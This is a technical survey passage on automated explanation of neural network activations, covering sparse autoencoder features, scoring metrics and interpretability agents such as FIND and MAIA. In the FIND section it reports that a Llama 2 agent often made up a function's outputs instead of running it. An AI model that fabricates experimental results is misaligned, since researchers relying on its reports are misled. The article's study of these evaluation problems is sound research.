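# Automated explanation of neural activations: agents that run experiments and explainers trained end to end

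## What it means to explain an activation

Automated explanation of neural activations means using one model, usually a language model, to describe in plain words what the internal numbers of another network respond to and represent. It is part of interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The parts of a trained network have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they do. They have done this by hand for some components, one at a time, but a network with tens of billions of parameters has far too many components to study this way.

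Two main kinds of system now explain activations. Interpretability agents are off-the-shelf language models with tools. They form a hypothesis about what a component does, run experiments on it and revise the hypothesis. Trained explainers are models trained directly on activations to produce text that predicts the network's behaviour, answers questions about it or allows the activation to be reconstructed. Both differ from one-pass labelling, an older and simpler procedure in which a model writes a single description from a handful of examples.

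### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is what the network computes at a given layer and token position while it processes an input. Activations change with every text, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. The subject model is the network whose activations are being studied.

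A transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

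The layers are either attention layers, which move information between token positions, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer, and its activation is one number per token. Neurons seem natural to label because a non-linear function acts on each one separately (one common choice replaces negative values with zero), which distinguishes them from all other directions in the layer. In the residual stream, by contrast, one could rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate there to be meaningful.

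Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers had reported as early as 2013 that individual neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* recounts.

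The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than a layer has dimensions. A high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If each concept gets its own direction, the presence of one concept looks like a faint trace of several others. This interference does little harm when most concepts are absent from most texts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important concepts when all five occurred often, but stored more, with some interference, when the concepts were rare.

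A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition, because responding to more than one situation can improve prediction. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three options, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

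Either way, the neuron may be the wrong unit to explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, each f(x) is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the squared reconstruction error and the strengths, and the second penalty drives most strengths to zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and most closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 directions. A feature is one such direction, treated as a single unit of meaning. The training objective does not take meaning into account, so features, like neurons, come without labels.

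### Three claims under one label

If someone labels a unit "the Golden Gate Bridge", the label could stand for any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

An **input claim** is about which inputs activate the unit. An **output claim** is about how the unit affects the text the model then produces. Both kinds of claim hold for the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature activates on mentions and pictures of the bridge, and when researchers turned it up, the model's responses began to focus on the bridge.

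Knowing what activates a neuron may not tell us what the neuron does. Consider a neuron that activates on full stops, an example from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a counter of sentences. The input claim is the same in both cases, but the neuron's function is different. The network might also not use the neuron's signal at all. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish between information that a network encodes and information that it uses in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Bricken and colleagues say that a good account of a feature should cover both when it is active and its downstream effects, and that the two should be consistent.

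A **content claim** describes what one activation vector encodes at one token of one text, whereas input and output claims generalise about a unit across many texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and obtained descriptions of the activation at the line break. According to these descriptions, the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". This claim about the model's state at that point could be true even if no single neuron or feature deserved the label "rabbit".

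The label of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is usually based on other texts in which the feature was active, so it may not describe the activation being explained. This is easy to overlook because an SAE gives a short list of active features for each activation, and it is natural to read their labels as the activation's content. If a feature labelled "years" also responds to Korean words, then a sentence about Korea will seem to contain a year.

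### The first automatic labels

Early automatic methods matched each neuron of a vision model to the nearest entry in a fixed list of concepts, so they could only find concepts on the list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) replaced the list with free text. Its system, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask marking the region responsible. To collect training data, the researchers showed these sets of images to paid annotators and asked what the marked regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models.

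From these data a captioning model learned the probability p(d | E) that a person would give description d for a set of image regions E. A small language model learned p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The subtraction lowers the scores of stock phrases that would fit almost any neuron, so more specific descriptions rank higher. Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures similarity between texts, to compare the generated descriptions with human ones. On a standard image classifier left out of the training data, MILAN scored 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the captioning model without the subtraction and 0.24 for NetDissect, one of the fixed-list methods. MILAN still labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a neuron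 that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

MILAN depended on tens of thousands of human descriptions. A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the OpenAI team behind *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found that a general-purpose model could write labels with no such training. Their subject model was GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons. They produced a description for every one of its 307,200 neurons in three steps:

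1. **Explain.** The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and picked the five with the highest activation for the neuron in question. GPT-4 received these excerpts, with the activation beside each token, and wrote a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received the description and some new excerpts, without the real activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token.
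3. **Score.** The correlation between predicted and real activations became the description's simulation score.

Most descriptions scored badly. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, roughly 0.6% of the total, and OpenAI remarked that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores also fell sharply as the subject model grew. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports an outside replication that used a cheaper simulator and got about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons.

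Both the neurons and the explainer probably contributed to the low scores. Human labellers still beat GPT-4, so there was room for a better explainer, but a better prompt was apparently not the way to get one. Lee and colleagues tried simpler ways of laying out the examples. These raised the score on random neurons from 0.096 to as much as 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no significant difference with GPT-4. The neurons were also a poor target. When Bills and colleagues instead searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to explain, the average score rose to 0.718. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the search optimised that same score. Even so, the size of the increase suggests that much of the problem came from choosing neurons as the unit to explain.

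### What the simulation score rewards

A description can get a high simulation score and still be seriously incomplete. For example, a neuron might activate strongly on years and weakly on the word "Korean", while its description mentions only "four-digit years". On a six-token text, the numbers might be as follows.

| Token | Back | in | 1959 | the | Korean | government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
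| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicted from the description | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have a mean of 10/6, or about 1.67. The correlation uses each entry's difference from that mean. Multiplying the two rows' differences token by token and adding the products gives 63.3. The squared differences sum to 51.3 for one row and 83.3 for the other, and the square root of the product of these sums is about 65.4. The correlation is therefore 63.3 / 65.4, or about 0.97.

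The description misses the neuron's second pattern entirely but still scores 0.97, only 0.03 below a perfect score, because the largest values dominate the correlation. A description that mentioned only "Korean", and so predicted 10 on the fifth token and 0 elsewhere, would score about 0.05 on the same text, though it also names one of the neuron's two patterns correctly. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions either, so predicting 8 or 5 for the year would also give 0.97.

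A description can also be too broad and still score well. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The score came from ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the random five will include one about once in 200 attempts. Otherwise the error goes undetected, and the description can get a perfect score.

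Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored 0.8 or higher by writing new test sentences for each. On average, the neuron activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures the change in the model's output, but it took a lot of compute and they mostly relied on correlation.

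### Better units, much the same procedure

The biggest change since 2023 is that researchers now mostly label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the preprint of work that Anthropic first released in 2024, compares 100 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus both to write the descriptions and to predict activations on new text. The features scored as significantly more interpretable on average. A simulation-style score is weak evidence that any one description is right, but it seems good enough for comparing features with neurons, since the same test is applied to both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, reaches the same conclusion on a larger scale and introduces five scoring methods that cost less than simulation. EleutherAI estimates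 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

The labelling step has changed less. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most work in automated interpretability back to the pipeline of Bills and colleagues. Neuronpedia, a public platform for SAE features, still bases its labels on that method, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) lists GPT-4o-mini as the platform's default explainer, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 available for better descriptions. Some researchers have added evidence about outputs, such as which next tokens a feature promotes. But according to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), the predominant approach is still to show a language model texts that activate the feature and ask what they mean. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues object that this describes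 what the examples have in common, which may not be what the feature represents. They cite studies in which such labels were too broad or missed the feature's effect on the output.

### Only examples that already activate the unit

Even with stronger explainers and cleaner units, one-pass labelling is limited by its choice of evidence. For the neuron that reaches 8 on years and 2 on "Korean", the five excerpts with the highest activations will almost certainly all contain years, so the explainer gets no evidence of the second pattern. Half of the excerpts used for scoring also come from the highest activations, and a rare pattern will seldom appear in the other half, so the score tends not to reflect what the explainer missed. SAE features have the same problem. *SAGE* (2025) criticises single-pass methods for failing on features that respond to several distinct patterns.

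The images that activate a neuron most also include no near misses. Hernandez and colleagues describe a vision neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Fifteen pictures of grass with animals are equally compatible with a neuron for grass, a neuron for animals outdoors and a neuron for the combination. Deciding between them requires a picture of an empty field, which will never be among the images that activate the neuron most.

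One-pass labelling has no step for requesting that picture. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes such methods as tools for one-shot hypothesis generation. Simulation grades the finished hypothesis, but the explainer does not receive the grade. Bills and colleagues got higher scores when they asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples, ran these through the subject model and had GPT-4 revise its description in light of the results. Interpretability agents use this testing and revision as their whole method. Trained explainers work from the activation itself instead of a set of examples, and their training penalises text that fails to predict the model's behaviour or to reconstruct the activation.

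## How the faithfulness of an explanation is measured

An explanation is faithful if it is true of the activation or computation it describes. Researchers have no list of correct descriptions to compare it with, so they test what follows from it. A description can be good in four senses, and each needs its own test. It is plausible if it sounds right to a person looking at some examples. It predicts well if a reader can use it to tell which inputs will activate the unit. It captures the unit's causal effect if changing the unit changes the model's output as the description implies. It is sufficient for reconstruction if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation's values.

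The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes similar distinctions for a feature that seems to be about sentiment. The feature may predict a text's sentiment, it may be useful for steering the model's tone, or the model may rely on it to judge sentiment. Most published scores measure prediction.

### Precision and recall

Take again the neuron that activates strongly on years and weakly on "Korean", with the description "four-digit years". On the text "Back in 1959 the Korean government", this description had a simulation score of 0.97. Two simpler measures count inputs and disregard how strong the activations are:

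precision = inputs that fit the description and activate the unit ÷ inputs that fit the description

recall = inputs that fit the description and activate the unit ÷ inputs that activate the unit

Only "1959" fits the description, and it activates the neuron, so precision is 1.0. The description covers one of the two tokens that activate the neuron, so recall is 0.5. The usual combined measure is their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.67 here.

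Now suppose someone corrects the description to "four-digit years and the word Korean". Precision and recall are both 1. But if the simulator predicts 10 for both tokens, its prediction for "Korean" is much too high, and the simulation score (the correlation) falls from 0.97 to 0.81 even though the description is better.

Counting has its own weakness, because the result depends on the threshold chosen for "active". Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 excludes "Korean" and increases the recall of the original description to 1.

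Huang and colleagues applied these measures in 2023 to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the description. Across 300 high-scoring descriptions, precision averaged 64% and recall 50%, the figures given earlier, and the average F1 score was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the descriptions did carry information, but they were wrong often enough to be risky to rely on. For instance, one neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence.

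These error rates are out of date, since they concern an early explainer and a kind of unit that researchers have largely stopped labelling. But the study also raised the problem of ambiguous descriptions, which remains. More than 30% of the full set of descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That description doesn't specify whether pasta counts as a related food item, and the answer affects both precision and recall.

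Both sets of sentences are necessary because test inputs written to fit a description can show that it is too broad, but will not reveal a pattern it leaves out. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that takes less compute but has this limitation. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. The description "four-digit years" would pass this test easily.

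### Detection and fuzzing

The two most common alternatives to simulation come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Both treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model receives the description and five shuffled excerpts, and marks each one as activating or not. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens between special marks, and the model judges whether all the marked tokens fit the description. Detection therefore tests whether the description picks out the right contexts, and fuzzing whether it picks out the right tokens. Either can be summed up as balanced accuracy:

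balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of non-activating examples rejected)

In the paper's main comparison, each feature had 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts, with ten of the activating ones from each tenth of the feature's activation range. The test therefore includes weak activations, which a selection of the strongest examples would miss. Median scores were about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.51 on both for random descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. Each test costs at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

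The same description can score very differently on different tests. One feature of the language model Gemma 2 9B was labelled "verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to this label, but the label was little help without marks because most sentences contain such a verb. A feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing required the scorer to tell marked links from other marked text, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the link would be active.

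Neither test is very sensitive to a pattern missing from the explanation. If a fifth of a feature's activating excerpts contain "Korean" and no year, a scorer relying on the explanation "four-digit years" will miss 20 of the 100 activating excerpts and classify the rest of the test correctly, for a detection score of 0.90. If an excerpt contains both "Korean" and a year, the omission doesn't lower the score.

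Descriptions that are too broad score even higher. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, and its description fits all of those but also a tenth of the others. The description's detection score is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. But in 1,000 ordinary excerpts, the description fits about 101, and the feature is active in only one of them, so precision is about 1%. SAE features are often at least this rare. Harder negative examples would help, and EleutherAI suggests taking them from texts that activate similar features.

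### Which metrics notice a wrong description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts nearly all of these methods into one framework. For every input i in a dataset, let aᵢ be the unit's activation and cᵢ the degree to which the description applies. An evaluation is then a function s(a, c) of the two lists. Methods differ in the function, the source of c (human labels, a language model, or the prompts of an image generator), the dataset, and whether they use whole inputs or single tokens. The framework covers 18 metrics from 19 studies.

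A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This tests plausibility, and mathematically it measures only recall. For example, a neuron that activates on pets might be tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet", although its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Of the three labels, only "pet" has an IoU of 1.

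Two sanity checks generalise this example. The missing labels test starts from a correct list c and deletes about half of its positive entries at random, which simulates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive entries until there are about twice as many, which simulates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of neurons for which it did, averaged over several vision and language settings.

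| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC (how well the description ranks active inputs above inactive ones) | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the highest activations | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, inputs chosen uniformly | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |

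To pass, a metric had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in these experiments and also in a matching theoretical test. Only correlation on uniformly chosen inputs, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall) passed. Most failures happened because the unit was rarely active. For units active on more than a tenth of inputs, extra labels lower every metric except recall. For a rare unit, the wrongly added inputs are such a small part of all inactive ones that balanced accuracy and AUC barely change.

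The simulation score misses extra labels because its few random inputs seldom include one that the description wrongly covers. The description "year 2000 and 2001" could get a perfect score for the same reason. The score still missed extra labels when Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 random inputs together with 25 from the top 0.2% of activations.

A drop of only 0.001 was enough to pass, so correlation could pass even when missing half of a neuron's patterns hardly lowered it, as with "Korean". Correlation also came first in a second experiment, which measured how reliably each metric scores correct descriptions above incorrect ones. But this experiment used units with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier, which typically represent one concept each. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about units with several patterns of different strengths, where correlation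 performs worst.

### Testing what the unit does

All the tests so far concern inputs. To test a claim about outputs, researchers change the unit and observe what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this by steering, which means holding a feature at a high value while the model generates text. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers repeat this with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then receives the description and the three sets of texts, and the description passes if the judge picks the set produced by the described feature, which would happen one time in three by chance.

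Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input test than descriptions based on the tokens a feature makes more likely, but worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For example, one feature activated mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about war. A description based only on the inputs would predict the wrong output. The feature promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars, which explains both results. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best, but even the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45–50% for features of MLP layers.

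Some of these failures probably come from the test, which the researchers call fairly noisy. The test can also be too lenient, because the alternatives come from random features and a vague description such as "conflict" may be enough to pick out the texts about war.

EleutherAI's intervention score avoids the multiple choice. For a description z, it is the average of

log p(z | text written while steering) − log p(z | text written normally),

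where p is the probability that a scorer model gives to the description after reading the text. A sufficiently strong push can make any model repeat the same few words, which are then trivial to describe, so scores are comparable only at equal strength. Both teams measure strength by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation. Features that are hard to describe by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects.

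Huang and colleagues used a test called the interchange intervention. For example, to test the explanation that a set of neurons represents years, they run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record those neurons' activations. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values. If the neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs in which the output changes as predicted. This test is stricter than steering because it checks for one specific computation, not only whether a unit can push the model towards a topic.

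The 2023 descriptions did badly here too. On tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons, except on numerical expressions. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs had far more effect than either group, so the descriptions were missing neurons that mattered. But it took hundreds of neurons to have much influence, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, so the failure is partly due to using individual neurons as the unit of explanation.

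### Passing one test and failing another

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a small example in which measures of prediction, causal effect and reconstruction give different results. The subject model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Munigety trained an SAE on the model's activations and found features that were highly selective for particular names and appeared to predict the answer very well.

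Switching off such a feature reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names by about 0.7, out of an average of 3.7. With fifteen of them off, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. More selective features tended to have less causal effect (a correlation of −0.56). The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activation, while the whole SAE accounted for 99.7%. A description such as "the answer is Anna" could therefore be correct for a feature that matters little to the model's answers, and it would leave out most of what the activation contains. These results come from one task in a very small model, and ablation can understate a feature's importance because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

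Reconstruction also differs from prediction because it depends on scale, which correlation ignores. A simulator that predicted 20 for "1959" and 0 elsewhere would still have a correlation of 0.97 on the six-token text, but its squared error would be 148, nearly three times the error from predicting the average for every token.

An explanation can also contain false statements even when activations can be reconstructed well from it. According to Munigety's summary, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recover 60–80% of the variance of activations in the largest models, but the rate of false claims in their explanations does not fall with training.

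### When the scorer is a language model

Nearly all of these tests use a language model to decide what a description implies. This model also sees the test examples, so it may be able to answer correctly without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well such guessing could work on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small.

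The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so in 91% of them the peak was on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token carries a mark got a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from code. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were at random positions, the rule would get 0.880 and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so random positions would not affect its score of 0.969.

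The language models may not have used these shortcuts. They rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the 16 cases per scorer where it gave the wrong answer, though Chen could not determine whether the number of marks influenced them. The risk is clearer for models trained on such data. A small network trained to predict activations from the stored excerpts, without descriptions, reached 83% of the score of the same network with descriptions.

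Simulation has a similar problem, because a simulator can score well by picking out the excerpts that look like top examples, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. On a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 data, a rule that predicts activity throughout the five top excerpts and none elsewhere had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

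A score is hard to interpret without a baseline in which the scorer is given another feature's description. On excerpts cut at random positions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was using the descriptions in that setting.

The score also depends on the scorer's ability. For the same descriptions, EleutherAI got higher simulation scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from Llama 3.1 70B. And when one model both writes and scores a description, it may interpret a vague phrase as intended where another reader would not. However, *C2R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human judgements 97.3% of the time on whether a feature would activate. This suggests that the judge interprets descriptions much as people do, but it cannot show that the descriptions are true, since people may find the same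 wrong description convincing.

Even an accurate score may not show that an explanation captures something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the features got fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained version. Many of the random model's features responded to only one or a few tokens, and "activates on this word" can be a correct description of such a feature.

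Vision researchers have tried to avoid both problems by using human labels and controlled images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match features to human-annotated concepts, then test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute. Of the metrics they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, which is easier than distinguishing trained networks from random ones.

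### Scores for one feature and averages over many

Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. A new random draw from the same corpus was enough to change which features scored best, and for simulation and detection, the top ten features in two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed, not its meaning.

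Averages are much steadier than scores for single features, because errors on single features largely cancel out. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a detection-style test five times on the same SAE and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. An average can support a comparison between very different SAEs, although Chanin found that it could not separate close variants. It is little help in judging whether one particular description is right.

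Some recent systems respond by combining tests. The agent in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, writes 12 inputs that should activate a feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not, then ranks competing descriptions on seven metrics, including detection, fuzzing and a judge's rating of coherence. The matched negatives solve much of the problem of overly broad descriptions. But all seven metrics assess either which inputs activate the feature or how plausible the description is. An optional steering test does not count towards the ranking by default.

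## The case for agents that run experiments

Researchers who build interpretability agents treat every description of a neuron or feature as a hypothesis. The explainer writes a description to fit a set of examples, so those examples can hardly refute it, and testing it requires new inputs. For example, if "four-digit years" is the right label, "1847" should activate the neuron in any sentence and "Korean" should not. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Tamar Rott Shaham says the goal is an AI researcher that can run such experiments on its own and learn from the results.

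Supporters also argue that agents are more practical because they need no training of their own, whereas MILAN had to be trained on human descriptions. Researchers give an off-the-shelf model instructions and tools, and the same set-up works on any network whose activations the tools can measure. A better general model should make a better agent with no further work. The agent also leaves a record of its tests, which a person can check.

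All the agents described here run some version of the same loop. The agent proposes one or more hypotheses, writes inputs to test them, measures the unit's activation on those inputs, and then keeps, drops or rewords each hypothesis. The agents differ mainly in what inputs they can create, how many hypotheses they consider at once and how they decide when to stop.

### Functions with known answers

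*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automated interpretability agent and a benchmark for it. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so their scores are now out of date. But the benchmark has a correct answer for every item, which studies of real neurons lack.

It contains more than 2,000 hidden functions. The agent cannot see a function's code and can only choose inputs and read the outputs. Most of the functions operate on numbers or strings. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by responding to words associated with a hidden concept. To build these, the researchers told a language model the concept and had it answer 1 or 0 for each word. The function returns

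s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers.

In one case the hidden concept was road transport. The GPT-4 agent first tested six everyday words. "Car" scored 0.98 and the rest scored almost nothing. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001) along with some words for emotions, guessed that the concept was related to transport, and tested that guess with "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004). In the last round, "motorcycle" scored 0.95, while "helicopter" and "submarine" scored about 0.001. The agent concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is close, but trains are ground vehicles too, and the low score for "train" suggested the narrower concept of road transport.

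A numeric example went wrong in a similar way. The function stays near 9.7 for low inputs and drops to 0.7 around x = 5.7. The agent chose a good experiment, testing every whole number from −50 to 50, and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It got the overall shape right but contradicted these measurements by reporting that the drop lay between −6 and 0, and the code it wrote returns 0.7 for every positive input.

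The table gives the success rates of agents given no starting examples. For numeric functions, success means the agent's code closely reproduces the function. For other functions, success means a separate model can use the agent's description to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would give 0.33.

| Agent's model | Numeric functions | String functions | Hidden concepts | Factual relations |
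|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

These results are good evidence that agents improve as the general model they use improves, since only the model changed and the correct answers were known. Llama 2 often made up the function's outputs instead of running it. GPT-4 ran about four rounds of experiments per function, compared with 1.4 for Llama 2.

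Even so, GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It had particular trouble with functions that behave differently in a small part of their input range. For example, some functions map countries to their capitals but return "undefined" for countries in Asia. An agent that doesn't try an Asian country will give a description that is right for most countries but omits the exception.

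Schwettmann and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without experiments, by giving it a fixed set of ten inputs, two of them related to the function. It scored 0.89 on hidden concepts, compared with 0.56 for the agent that had to choose all its inputs itself. The agent tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. When GPT-4 started with the fixed inputs and could then run experiments, it again scored 0.89 on concepts. On factual relations it scored 0.92, compared with 0.74 for the fixed inputs alone and 0.78 for experiments alone. Experiments therefore seem to work best when added to good examples. Accordingly, most later agents start with the inputs that activate a unit most.

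### Experiments on images

MAIA, the system in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), brought the method to real neurons in vision models. It used GPT-4V, an early model that could take images as input, and its results too belong to an earlier generation. GPT-4V writes short Python programs that call a set of tools:

- One tool fetches the 15 photographs from a standard image collection that activate the neuron most, with the responsible regions highlighted.
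- An image generator turns a written prompt into a new picture.
- An image editor changes one element of a picture, for instance replacing a dog with a lion while leaving the grass as it was.
- A fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the hypotheses, describes the highlighted regions. This is meant to limit confirmation bias.

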